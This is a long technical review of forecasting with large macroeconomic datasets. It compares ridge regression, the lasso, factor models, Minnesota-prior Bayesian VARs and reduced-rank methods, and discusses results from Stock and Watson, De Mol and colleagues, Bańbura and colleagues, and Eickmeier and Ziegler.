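Heavy shrinkage is nearly as good as averaging when the signal is common. Light shrinkage does much better than averaging or OLS when the signal is specific, but it is still far from the 1.005 that a regression on the right series would achieve. Ridge regression's multipliers depend on how the predictors move together, not on the target, so it shrinks a useful component as much as a useless one of the same size.

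### Three methods, much the same forecast

De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008), in *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*, compared principal components, ridge regression and the lasso on the 131-series Stock-Watson dataset. They forecast industrial production growth and the change in annual consumer price inflation over the next twelve months. Each regression used the latest ten years of data and only the current month's values of the predictors. The benchmark was a random walk with drift for both the logarithm of production and annual inflation.

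They set the ridge penalty so that the regression left a chosen share of the target's variance unexplained in data from 1959 to 1969, and then held the penalty fixed. The lasso penalty varied over time to keep a chosen number of predictors in the regression. The table gives MSEs relative to the random walk for 1971 to 2002.

| Method | Setting | Industrial production | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
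| Principal components | 1 component | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| | 3 components | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| | 10 components | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| | 75 components | 1.56 | 1.69 |
| Ridge | 10% unexplained | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| | 50% unexplained | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| | 90% unexplained | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Lasso | 1 predictor | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| | 10 predictors | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| | 75 predictors | 1.10 | 1.06 |

With a sensible setting, each method reduced the MSE by around 40 percent. The best settings are known only in hindsight, but ridge regression was not very sensitive to the choice. Leaving between 30 and 70 percent of the variance unexplained gave relative MSEs between 0.56 and 0.66 for both targets. For production, the ridge forecasts had a correlation of up to 0.93 with forecasts from ten principal components, and the correlation was highest for the penalties that forecast best. The ridge forecasts were also much smoother.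 With 50 percent of the variance unexplained, their variance was 39 percent of the target's, compared with 97 percent for ten components.

These results fit the formula. At the 50 percent setting for production, $\nu$ was 292. A ten-year window leaves 108 usable months for a twelve-month forecast, so $\lambda$ was about 2.7. In a panel of 131 standardised series, a component that explains 15 percent of the variance has an eigenvalue of about 20 and keeps 88 percent of its OLS coefficient. One that explains 1 percent keeps only a third. Most of the gain came before 1985. From 1985 to 2002, the relative MSE for production was 1.03 with ridge regression at this setting and 1.13 with ten components. Gradual weighting limited the loss, but neither method beat the random walk.

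De Mol and colleagues also proved that ridge forecasts can approach the best possible forecast as the numbers of series and months grow, provided that the penalty grows with the number of series. The hundred-series example shows why. With $K$ series, the best coefficient on each is $1/(K+1)$, so a larger panel calls for smaller coefficients, but the eigenvalue of the common component rises to $K+1$. A larger penalty can therefore remove more noise without weakening the common signal. Doubling both the panel and $\lambda$, from 100 series and 10 to 200 series and 20, leaves the multiplier on the common component at 0.91 and lowers the multiplier on the others from 0.09 to 0.05.

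The proof requires the factors to be pervasive, but it allows more series than months. The ridge forecast approaches the best forecast from the observed series even if the parts of the series that the factors don't explain are correlated in any pattern. The guaranteed convergence rate is slower than the one known for principal components, but that rate requires stricter assumptions.

### Does a handful of series do as well?

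The lasso replaces the squared penalty with $\nu\sum_i|\beta_i|$. If the predictors are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, this subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each OLS coefficient, or sets the coefficient to zero if the subtraction would change its sign. When that amount is 0.1, a coefficient of 0.30 becomes 0.20 and one of 0.05 becomes zero. A ridge multiplier of one half would give 0.15 and 0.025. The lasso produces a sparse model, in which only a few series have nonzero coefficients, while ridge regression and factor models are dense.

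Sparse models have two attractions. The selection depends on the target, so the lasso can keep a series that helps forecast housing starts even if it contributes little to the panel's overall variance. A short list of predictors also seems easier to interpret. If ten series forecast as well as 131, a reader might conclude that those ten drive the economy.

De Mol and colleagues' results do not support that conclusion. They compared the series the lasso chose at the start and end of the test when it kept about ten. These generally came from the same economic categories, but the individual series differed. Some were familiar from small models, such as commodity prices and interest rate spreads, while others were sectoral production figures or regional housing data. They attribute this instability mainly to collinearity, meaning that many series carry nearly the same information, though they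 also suspect that the relationships changed.

The hundred-series example shows how an unstable selection can still forecast well. When the signal is common, any twelve of the series give the same expected squared error of 1.15, so chance determines which twelve the lasso selects. The forecast's accuracy is not evidence that the other 88 series are irrelevant, and averaging all 100 does better. Stock and Watson (2012), in *Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors*, are also sceptical of reading economic meaning into the selected variables.

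Other econometricians see more promise in sparsity, at least when combined with shrinkage. *Combining Shrinkage and Sparsity in Conjugate Vector Autoregressive Models* (2020) applies both to a VAR with 165 variables and five lags, or 826 coefficients per equation including the constant. In simulations, combining them gave more precise coefficient estimates when the true process was sparse. Whether macroeconomic data meet that condition is disputed, and as with averaging, the answer depends on whether the signal for a given target is common to many series or specific to a few.

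### Is there anything useful beyond the first few factors?

Stock and Watson instead asked whether a forecaster who already uses five principal components can gain from adding the rest. Their data were 143 quarterly US series from 1960 to 2008. They computed the components from the 109 most detailed series and forecast each of the 143.

Every method tested multiplies the OLS coefficient on each component by a number that depends on its t-statistic, and so on how well the component predicts the target. A ridge multiplier depends instead on how much of the panel's variation the component explains. A pretest sets the multiplier to one if the t-statistic exceeds a threshold and to zero otherwise. Bagging smooths that jump by averaging pretest forecasts over many resampled datasets. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) averages over models with different sets of components, so the multiplier rises smoothly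 with the t-statistic. The fourth method uses a flexible logistic curve for the multiplier.

For each forecast between 1985 and 2008, Stock and Watson used the latest 100 quarters, removed the effect of four lags of the target, and applied the methods to 50 components. They chose each method's settings by cross-validation, which leaves out part of the sample and checks how well the model predicts it. The table gives each method's median RMSE across the 143 series, relative to the five-factor forecast.

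| Method | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS on 50 components | 1.110 | 1.087 | 1.066 |
| Pretest | 1.048 | 1.030 | 1.048 |
| Bagging | 1.022 | 1.011 | 1.016 |
| BMA | 1.014 | 1.009 | 1.014 |
| Logistic curve | 1.027 | 1.019 | 1.022 |

No method beat the five factors for the typical series, but the better methods came close. BMA's relative RMSE of 1.014 corresponds to a relative MSE of about 1.03. Stock and Watson suggest that the rolling test is slightly biased against shrinkage, because 100 quarters is a short sample for choosing the settings. A full-sample cross-validation gave median ratios slightly below one, but it is biased in favor of shrinkage. They conclude that the true ratio is probably close to one.

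The averages hide differences across series. One quarter ahead, BMA's median RMSE was 8 percent lower than the five-factor forecast's for inventories and orders and 3.5 percent lower for housing, but about 3 percent higher for production, employment and the components of GDP. One might expect housing to contain a signal that the leading factors miss, but five of the six housing series are regional figures or closely related totals, so they are not independent evidence. The methods also used the components very differently. BMA put at least 90 percent of its squared weight on the first five components for about a quarter of the series, but only about 5 percent for another quarter.

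The methods that Stock and Watson tested treat all 50 components alike until the t-statistics separate them, which is hard to do with only 100 quarters of data. The five-factor benchmark instead assumes that large components matter most, and ridge regression makes a gradual version of the same assumption. The test therefore doesn't show how well ridge regression or Bayesian VARs forecast.

### The Minnesota prior

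Ridge regression towards zero suits growth rates, but it is a poor choice for a VAR in levels. The best simple guess for next month's employment is close to this month's, so the coefficient on its own latest value should be near one. The Minnesota prior, which Robert Litterman developed, builds this in. It centres every equation on

$$y_{i,t}=c_i+\delta_i\,y_{i,t-1}+u_{i,t},$$

with $\delta_i=1$ for series that trend or drift and $\delta_i=0$ for those that return quickly to their average. All other coefficients have a prior mean of zero. In the version that Bańbura and colleagues use, the coefficient on series $j$ at lag $k$ in the equation for series $i$ has a prior standard deviation of

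$$\frac{\ell}{k}\cdot\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_j}.$$

The ratio $\sigma_i/\sigma_j$ adjusts for units, using the residual standard deviations from univariate autoregressions. Dividing by $k$ shrinks distant lags more, because recent data are usually more informative. The constant $\ell$ controls the overall tightness. When it is zero, the data have no influence and every forecast is a random walk with drift or a constant, and as it goes to infinity the estimate approaches OLS. Litterman's original version also shrinks the lags of other series more than a series' own lags. Bańbura and colleagues drop this distinction to make the calculation much faster.

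They estimate the model by adding artificial observations to the data and running OLS on the longer dataset. One of these observations sets employment and its previous value both to $\sigma_i/\ell$ and everything else to zero. A coefficient of one on the previous value fits this observation perfectly. With $\ell=0.035$, a coefficient of 0.93 misses it by two residual standard deviations, so the estimate will be that far from one only if the actual data strongly support it. The largest calculation is inverting a 1,704 × 1,704 matrix, which is easy for a modern computer.

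The prior has to tighten as the system grows, because many individually small coefficients can together have a large effect. Suppose for simplicity that the lagged series are uncorrelated and each has variance $\sigma_j^2$. The lags of the $n-1$ other series then contribute a prior variance to the forecast of

$$\sigma_i^2\,\ell^2\,(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{13}\frac{1}{k^2}\approx 1.57\,\ell^2\,(n-1)\,\sigma_i^2.$$

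With seven variables and $\ell=0.262$, this is 0.65 times the residual variance. With the same $\ell$ and 131 variables, it is 14 times, which is an absurd belief about next month's employment. Lowering $\ell$ to 0.035 reduces it to 0.25 times.

Bańbura and colleagues chose $\ell$ so that each system fitted employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate as closely, on average, as an unshrunk three-variable VAR did in the 1960s. This gave 0.262 for seven variables, 0.108 for 20 and 0.035 for 131. Litterman had shown that shrinkage helps with as few as six variables, but in a forty-variable model he also excluded most variables from each equation, leaving about ten. Bańbura and colleagues set out to show that a tighter prior makes such exclusions unnecessary.

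### From three variables to 131

The three-variable system contains employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate. The seven-variable system adds commodity prices, two measures of bank reserves and the money stock. The 20-variable system adds the main aggregates, such as income, consumption, industrial production, housing starts and stock prices. The largest system contains the full dataset. Every system estimated with shrinkage has 13 lags. The three-variable VAR and the FAVAR, which adds three factors to the same three variables, use OLS with lags chosen by BIC. The table gives MSEs relative to a random walk with drift for 1971 to 2003.

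| Target | Months ahead | 3 variables | 7, shrunk | 20, shrunk | 131, shrunk | FAVAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| | 3 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| | 12 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Consumer prices | 1 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| | 3 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| | 12 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
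| Federal funds rate | 1 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| | 3 | 1.29 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.16 |
| | 12 | 1.59 | 1.71 | 1.48 | 1.93 | 1.46 |

Bańbura and colleagues' main comparison uses a different small model, a three-variable VAR with 13 lags and no shrinkage. This is a weak benchmark because it estimates 40 coefficients per equation from ten years of data. Choosing the lags by BIC lowers its MSE in 11 of the 12 cases, sometimes by almost half. The ratio of the large model's MSE to that of each small VAR shows how much the choice matters.

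| Target | Small VAR | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 13 lags | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| | BIC lags | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Consumer prices | 13 lags | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| | BIC lags | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Federal funds rate | 13 lags | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| | BIC lags | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.21 |

Against the stronger version, the large model's gains remain substantial for employment, at 32 to 50 percent, but fall to between 9 and 22 percent for consumer prices. For the funds rate a year ahead, the large model's forecasts are less accurate than the stronger version's.

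Much of the improvement comes from the first 20 variables. For employment, going from three variables to 20 achieves 60 to 78 percent of the total reduction in MSE, depending on the horizon. For prices, the 20-variable system is almost as good as the largest. Bańbura and colleagues conclude that forecasters do not need the sectoral detail. This seems right for prices, but for employment the full dataset lowers the MSE by a further 9 to 25 percent, which a forecaster might well want.

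The unshrunk seven-variable VAR with 13 lags, the earlier example of overfitting, has a relative MSE of 7.56 for employment one month ahead. An error this large is to be expected. Each equation has 91 slope coefficients, and if the first 13 months of each window serve only as lags, 107 months remain to estimate them. The formula $1+K/(T-K-1)$ then gives an error variance about seven times what it would be if the coefficients were known. Choosing the lags by BIC lowers the relative MSE to 0.76, and shrinkage lowers it to 0.67, so with seven variables, short lags achieve most of the reduction that shrinkage does. A year ahead, the VAR with short lags forecasts employment better than the shrunk VAR, with a relative MSE of 0.82 against 1.21.

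The FAVAR is also sensitive to lag length. With three factors and 13 lags, estimated by OLS, its relative MSE for employment one month ahead is 3.02, compared with 0.52 in the table. With lags chosen by BIC, it beats the small VAR at every horizon and for every target, and for employment it is marginally better than the 20-variable Bayesian VAR. The 131-variable system is more accurate still, except for the funds rate a year ahead. De Mol and colleagues found ridge and factor forecasts equally accurate with the same dataset, but they transformed all the series to be stationary and estimated one equation at a time, whereas this comparison uses levels and whole systems. The large VAR's advantage may therefore come partly from how it handles trends and persistence.

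### Repairing the interest rate forecast

The results for the funds rate point the same way. A VAR can be rewritten in terms of monthly changes:

$$\Delta z_t=c-(I-A_1-\dots-A_p)\,z_{t-1}+\text{terms in past changes}+u_t.$$

The matrix in brackets contains the effects of the variables' levels on their next changes. With 131 variables, each equation has 131 such effects, and small errors in them can accumulate when the forecaster iterates the system twelve months ahead. Bańbura and colleagues therefore add a prior that pulls the whole matrix towards zero. Econometricians also call this inexact differencing because it moves the model towards a VAR in changes without imposing one exactly.

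With this addition, the 131-variable system's relative MSE for the funds rate a year ahead falls from 1.93 to 0.92, and for employment from 0.78 to 0.50. The 20-variable system improves to 0.93 and 0.60. The seven-variable system also improves for employment, from 1.21 to 0.65, but remains poor for the funds rate at 1.61. The two larger systems' funds rate forecasts are still only 7 or 8 percent better than a random walk at this horizon, so much of the improvement comes from no longer doing worse than the random walk.

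This also complicates the comparison with the small VAR, which has no shrinkage of either kind, because part of the large model's advantage could come from the prior instead of the extra series. Comparing systems that all use the prior is a fairer way to measure the value of more data. The 131-variable system's MSE is 23 to 40 percent below the seven-variable system's for employment and 14 to 27 percent below it for prices. More series therefore seem to help, but this comparison doesn't show how a well-shrunk three-variable VAR would have performed.

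### Shrinking and reducing the rank together

A 131-variable VAR shrunk with a Minnesota prior still has 131 separate sources of movement. If the economy has only a few common drivers, the true coefficient matrix is close to low rank, but the prior does not build in this structure. A rank restriction does, although the remaining coefficients still contain sampling error.

A simple example shows why combining shrinkage with a rank restriction might help. It has 20 series, one lag, 300 months of data, and uncorrelated predictors with variance one. The true coefficient matrix has rank one, so a single combination of last month's values predicts everything that can be predicted. Large-sample results for random matrices give the approximate forecast error from estimating this matrix, expressed here as a share of the predictable variance. An error of one means the forecast is no better than one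 that ignores the predictors. The predictable variance averages 1.3 percent of the noise variance in the weak case and 5.3 percent in the strong case. Each shrinkage amount is the best possible one.

| Estimate of the coefficient matrix | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | 5.00 | 1.25 |
| Shrink all coefficients in proportion | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Keep only the leading combination | 0.69 | 0.14 |
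| Keep the leading combination and shrink it | 0.44 | 0.12 |

Reducing the rank removes the noise in nineteen of the twenty directions. The remaining direction is noisy too, and OLS overstates its strength because the leading combination is the one that fits best in the sample. Shrinking it corrects for this, which matters a great deal when the signal is weak and hardly at all when it is strong.

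Carriero, Kapetanios and Marcellino (2009), in *Forecasting Large Datasets with Bayesian Reduced Rank Multivariate Models*, which appeared in a journal in 2011, tested this idea on US time series. They compared three models:

- **Reduced-rank regression:** This is the classical estimate, with a rank restriction and no shrinkage.
- **Shrink, then reduce:** The forecaster first estimates the whole system with shrinkage, then replaces the estimated coefficient matrix with one of lower rank. Starting from shrunk coefficients avoids the overfitted OLS estimate on which the classical method relies.
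- **Geweke's reduced-rank Bayesian VAR:** John Geweke's 1996 model writes the coefficient matrix as a product of two thin matrices from the outset and places priors on both, so estimation imposes the rank and the shrinkage together.

All three are reduced-rank VARs and not index models, so the weights on the series can differ from lag to lag.

The competitors were factor models, large Bayesian VARs and multivariate boosting, which builds up a forecasting model in many small steps. Carriero, Kapetanios and Marcellino found that combining shrinkage and rank reduction made forecasts substantially more accurate than using either separately. This held for the full set of variables and for industrial production growth, inflation and the federal funds rate individually. Simulations with bootstrapped data, artificial samples built from the actual data, supported the finding. Such simulations help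 to rule out luck in a particular sample, but they inherit the features of the original data, so they are weak evidence of whether the gain would survive a change in how the economy behaves.

Other econometricians combine shrinkage and rank restrictions at different stages of estimation. Bernardini and Cubadda, in *Macroeconomic forecasting and structural analysis through regularized reduced-rank regression*, shrink the covariances between the series and their past before calculating the canonical correlations. In large samples this gives the same answer as the ordinary method, but it is more numerically stable in medium-sized systems, where the covariance matrices are difficult to invert reliably. *Robust Forecasting by Regularization* (2013) first condenses the predictors into principal components and then runs a reduced-rank regression on them. The second step addresses the main criticism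 of principal components by separating the combinations that drive the targets from those that only describe the predictors.

*Subspace Shrinkage in Conjugate Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* (Huber and Koop, 2021) combines a large VAR with a factor model, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose between them. The prior pulls the VAR towards the set of forecasts that a factor model could produce, rather than towards particular coefficient values. The data determine both the strength of the pull and the number of factors. In simulations the method found the right number of factors, and with a large US dataset it improved some forecasts. This claim is more cautious than the one Carriero, Kapetanios and Marcellino make for their models.

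For series in levels, a rank restriction conflicts with the Minnesota prior, because the prior is centred on random walks, which imply a coefficient matrix of full rank. To combine the two, a forecaster has to model changes instead of levels or leave each series' own lags outside the restriction, as in the index-augmented autoregression.

Recent work sometimes restricts the rank for reasons other than accuracy. *Bayesian precision factor models for high-dimensional macroeconomic time series* (2026) uses a reduced-rank VAR for FRED-QD, the quarterly counterpart of FRED-MD, because the posterior distribution of the unrestricted version is difficult to explore by simulation. It also reports that estimating the rank from a ridge regression, by counting the singular values above a threshold, works only when there are several times as many periods as variables. When the two numbers are about equal,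 estimation noise spreads across every direction and obscures the true rank. The full FRED-MD sample has more than six times as many months as series and may be long enough, but the ten-year windows in De Mol and colleagues' and Bańbura and colleagues' tests contain fewer months than series.

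## By how much did factor forecasts beat small VARs in the first large comparisons?

In Stock and Watson's 2002 test, the main factor forecast had a lower MSE than the small VAR for all eight targets at all three horizons. The reduction ranged from 8 to 51 percent, with a median of 23 percent (about 12 percent in RMSE). Most later comparisons, especially those outside the United States, found smaller gains, and some found none.

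Four of the eight targets measure real activity: industrial production, personal income excluding government transfers, manufacturing and trade sales, and nonfarm employment. The other four measure inflation in consumer prices, consumer prices excluding food and energy, the consumption deflator (the price index for household spending in the national accounts) and producer prices. The forecasts look 6, 12 and 24 months ahead and cover 1970 to 1998. In the main version, the BIC sets the number of factors from the 215 series (up to four), the number of months of values for each factor (up to three) and the number of lags of the target (up to six).

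Stock and Watson also compared the factor forecasts with a leading indicator model and a Phillips curve, which were harder to beat than the AR and the three-variable VAR. A leading indicator model regresses the target on its own lags and on series that tend to move before it. Stock and Watson used eleven such series for real activity, including building permits, help-wanted advertising and the gap between long and short interest rates, and eight for inflation. The Phillips curve predicts inflation from unemployment, and their version also allowed for food and energy prices and for the wage and price controls of the early 1970s.

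### Real activity

The table gives MSEs relative to the AR. For the forecasts in the last two columns, the number of factors is fixed in advance and only the target's own lags are chosen by BIC.

| Target | Months ahead | Small VAR | Leading indicators | Main factor forecast | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 6 | 1.01 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
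| | 12 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 1.06 | 0.63 |
| | 24 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 0.57 | 1.12 | 0.76 |
| Personal income | 6 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| | 12 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| | 24 | 0.98 | 1.29 | 0.70 | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Sales | 6 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| | 12 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| | 24 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Employment | 6 | 1.06 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
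| | 12 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| | 24 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 0.82 | 1.03 | 0.72 |

The small VAR's MSE is never more than 3 percent below the AR's, so adding inflation and the Treasury bill rate to the target's own past values barely improves the forecast. A factor forecast that beats the AR therefore beats this VAR by about as much.

One factor adds little. The first factor mainly tracks output and employment, so it probably repeats much of what the target's own lags contain. Most of the gain comes from adding the second, which tracks interest rate spreads, unemployment and capacity utilisation. Two factors are usually enough, although a third lowers the relative MSE two years ahead from 0.76 to 0.58 for production and from 0.88 to 0.72 for income. Once the factors are included, the target's own lags hardly matter. With two factors and no lags, the relative MSE for production a year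 ahead is 0.55. Stock and Watson found this surprising because it means a few factors capture nearly everything predictable about these series.

The small VAR contains a short-term interest rate but no spread, so some of its disadvantage may come from which three variables it has rather than from having only three. The leading indicator model, which includes spreads, matches the factor forecast for production six months ahead. For employment, it beats the main factor forecast at both 6 and 12 months. The main factor forecast's larger error at 12 months seems to come from the BIC's choices, since a forecast with two factors has a relative MSE of 0.77, against 0.89 for the leading indicators. At six months, the leading indicators beat the two-factor forecast as well.

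Two years ahead, the leading indicator model does worse than the AR for every real target. Estimation error is a likely cause. Even with only one month of each indicator, the model has eleven weights to estimate, and in 1970 there were fewer than a hundred observations of two-year growth, which overlapped heavily.

### Inflation

For inflation, the best simple version used a single factor with lags of inflation.

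| Target | Months ahead | Small VAR | Leading indicators | Phillips curve | Main factor forecast | One factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 6 | 1.04 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| | 12 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| | 24 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Excluding food and energy | 6 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| | 12 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
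| | 24 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Consumption deflator | 6 | 1.15 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| | 12 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| | 24 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Producer prices | 6 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| | 12 | 1.29 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| | 24 | 1.18 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

The small VAR improves noticeably on the AR only for consumer prices, by 8 or 9 percent at the two longer horizons. The main factor forecast beats every rival in six of the twelve rows, but in none of the two-year-ahead rows. With one factor, the forecast does so in eleven of the twelve.

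These factor forecasts need lags of inflation. Without them, the year-ahead forecasts have relative MSEs between 1.30 and 2.40. This is probably because the target is average future inflation minus inflation in the latest month. If a jump in petrol prices raises monthly inflation from 3 to 6 percent at an annual rate and inflation then falls back to 3, the target is −3. Recent inflation readings show such a spike, but the common factors mostly don't capture it.

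Since the first factor mainly tracks output and employment, the one-factor forecast resembles a Phillips curve with a broad index of activity in place of unemployment. For consumer prices a year ahead, using the index instead of unemployment lowers the relative MSE from 0.82 to 0.64. In a separate 1999 study, Stock and Watson built the factor only from measures of real activity, and the resulting forecast had an MSE about 10 percent lower than that of the best year-ahead forecasts above. One would expect this if unemployment, capacity utilisation and the other activity series are noisy measures of the same economic slack.

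Stock and Watson settled on one factor for inflation and two for real activity as good choices after seeing the results. The main version, in which the specification was selected anew at each date, is therefore the fairer guide to what a forecaster could have achieved.

### How firm is the 0.57?

The relative MSE of 0.57 for production a year ahead has a standard error of 0.27. An ordinary 95 percent interval runs from 0.04 to 1.10, which includes both a near-perfect forecast and one worse than the AR. The figure is based on 336 monthly forecasts, but they span only 28 separate years and a handful of recessions.

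Stock and Watson also estimated how much weight the factor forecast deserves in a mixture with the AR forecast:

$$y^{h}_{t+h} = w\,\hat y^{\,\text{factor}}_{t+h} + (1-w)\,\hat y^{\,\text{AR}}_{t+h} + u_{t+h}.$$

If $w$ is zero, the factor forecast adds nothing to the AR. The estimated $w$ exceeds one half exactly when the factor forecast has the lower MSE. For production a year ahead, it is 0.76 with a standard error of 0.13, almost six standard errors above zero but only two above one half. The factors therefore almost certainly contained information that the AR lacked, but the size of the improvement remains very uncertain. The evidence of better accuracy is stronger for sales, where the weight is 0.99 with a standard error of 0.15, but there is hardly any for employment, where it is 0.63 with a standard error of 0.18.

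The small VAR's weight for production is 0.75, but its standard error is 0.68. The weight and the VAR's relative MSE of 0.97 together imply a correlation of about 0.97 between the VAR's errors and the AR's. The two forecasts were too similar to determine from the data which deserves more weight.

The other targets provide less independent evidence than 24 wins out of 24 might suggest, because production, income, sales and employment all fall in the same recessions and the 12-month and 24-month forecasts overlap.

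Part of the advantage for inflation may also come from comparing direct factor forecasts with an iterated VAR. Among autoregressions with four lags, as in this VAR, direct year-ahead forecasts of prices, wages and money had an MSE 13 percent lower than iterated ones. The main factor forecast's MSE for inflation at that horizon averages 0.79 times the VAR's. If iterating raised the VAR's MSE by the same proportion, using a direct VAR would raise the ratio to about 0.91. For real activity, comparing direct with iterated forecasts probably favoured the VAR.

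The fully revised data are another reason for caution. Averaging many series should dilute a revision to any one of them, but not revisions that affect output, employment and sales together.

The leading indicator model, on the other hand, looks better than it should. Stock and Watson had picked its indicators partly for how well they forecast over the previous two decades, much of which falls within the test period. A forecaster in 1970 would not have had that list. They therefore regard the factor model's narrow wins over the leading indicator model as more encouraging than they appear. The argument is reasonable and also applies to the factor model's losses on employment. The small VAR had no comparable advantage, since its three variables are a standard choice.

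### What 46 studies found

Eickmeier and Ziegler (2006), in *How good are dynamic factor models at forecasting output and inflation?*, collected 45,111 results from 46 studies for statistical analysis and expressed each as the factor model's RMSE relative to a benchmark's. They dropped about 14 percent of the results as outliers. They counted most measures of real activity as output.

| Benchmark | Output, mean | Output, median | Inflation, mean | Inflation, median |
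|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.879 | 0.843 | 0.916 | 0.860 |
| AR and similar univariate models | 0.967 | 0.970 | 1.026 | 1.020 |
| VAR | 0.945 | 0.927 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Single equation with indicators | 0.939 | 0.929 | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| Other large-dataset methods | 1.010 | 1.005 | 1.069 | 1.057 |

These are relative RMSEs, which are closer to one than the relative MSEs that Stock and Watson report. Squaring the medians for the VAR comparison gives relative MSEs of about 0.86 for output and 0.99 for inflation. The corresponding medians in Stock and Watson's test are 0.70 and 0.79. The typical gain over a VAR was therefore about half as large as in their study for output, and it almost disappeared for inflation.

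The mean relative MSE equals the square of the mean relative RMSE plus the variance of the relative RMSEs. With standard deviations of 0.178 for output and 0.204 for inflation, the mean relative MSE against VARs is about 0.92 for output and 1.02 for inflation. For inflation, an average RMSE gain of 1 percent therefore corresponds to an average MSE loss of 2 percent.

Eickmeier and Ziegler then regressed the ratios on features of each study. Factor models did better with more series and longer samples, and better for US output than for output in the euro area or the United Kingdom. For output, their advantage shrank as the horizon grew, contrary to what Stock and Watson found between 6 and 12 months. For inflation, the horizon made no difference. Whether a study used direct or iterated forecasts also made little difference.

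Rolling estimation windows lowered the relative RMSE by 10 percentage points for output and 16 for inflation compared with expanding windows. Eickmeier and Ziegler take this as a sign that the factors or their loadings change over time. But the window also affects the benchmark's errors, so a lower ratio does not necessarily mean that the factor forecasts became more accurate. In Stock and Watson's later test with 131 series, discarding old data raised the average MSE of every method.

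The number of results also greatly overstates the amount of evidence. A single study by Lin and Tsay supplied more than 8,800 of them, roughly half of those in the output regression, and 13 of the 46 studies used some version of the Stock-Watson dataset. When Eickmeier and Ziegler allowed for correlation among results from the same study or dataset, many effects were no longer statistically significant, including the effect of the number of series on output forecasts. They also checked whether the inventors of a factor method reported better results for it. They found signs of this for output, but these also disappeared after the correction.

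The journal version, *How successful are dynamic factor models at forecasting output and inflation?* (2008), again finds that factor models forecast better than small models and slightly worse than pooled forecasts, which average the predictions of many models. It also reports better results for euro-area inflation than for US inflation, a difference that was not significant in the 2006 regressions.

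### Eleven countries before the euro

Factor models played a more modest role in an early test on European data. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting in the Euro Area*, Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2000) used about 580 series starting in 1982, around 50 for each of the eleven countries that first adopted the euro. They forecast inflation, unemployment, industrial production and GDP one, two and four quarters ahead for 1993 to 1997. Both the three-variable VARs and the factor models produced direct forecasts, which avoids the mismatch in the American study.

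A forecaster can predict the euro-area total directly or predict each country's value and take a GDP-weighted average. The averaged forecasts usually did better. The table gives their MSEs relative to an AR for the whole area. The factor forecasts use factors estimated separately for each country.

| Target | Quarters ahead | Country ARs | Country VARs | Country factor models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
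| Inflation | 1 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| | 2 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| | 4 | 0.90 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Unemployment | 1 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| | 2 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| | 4 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Industrial production | 1 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| | 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| | 4 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GDP | 1 | 0.94 | 2.21 | 1.58 |
| | 2 | 0.91 | 3.96 | 3.54 |
| | 4 | 1.09 | 4.48 | 3.98 |

The factor models beat the VARs in seven of the twelve rows, lose in three and tie in two. For production, where the American gains were large, they never beat the VARs. Marcellino and colleagues nevertheless found that factor models regularly beat VARs in forecasts for the individual countries. But the VARs were weak benchmarks, beating a plain AR in only a third of the country forecasts. Across all targets and horizons, the averaged country ARs did best.

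The GDP figures look very bad, and Marcellino and colleagues suggest this is because GDP was unusually calm in the mid-1990s. The AR's error fell to about half its historical size, while the other models did no worse than in the past. This explanation fits the results one quarter ahead but does not fully fit those a year ahead, where the RMSE was about 1.9 percent of GDP for the VARs and 1.8 for the factor models, compared with about 1.5 for the AR over the full sample.

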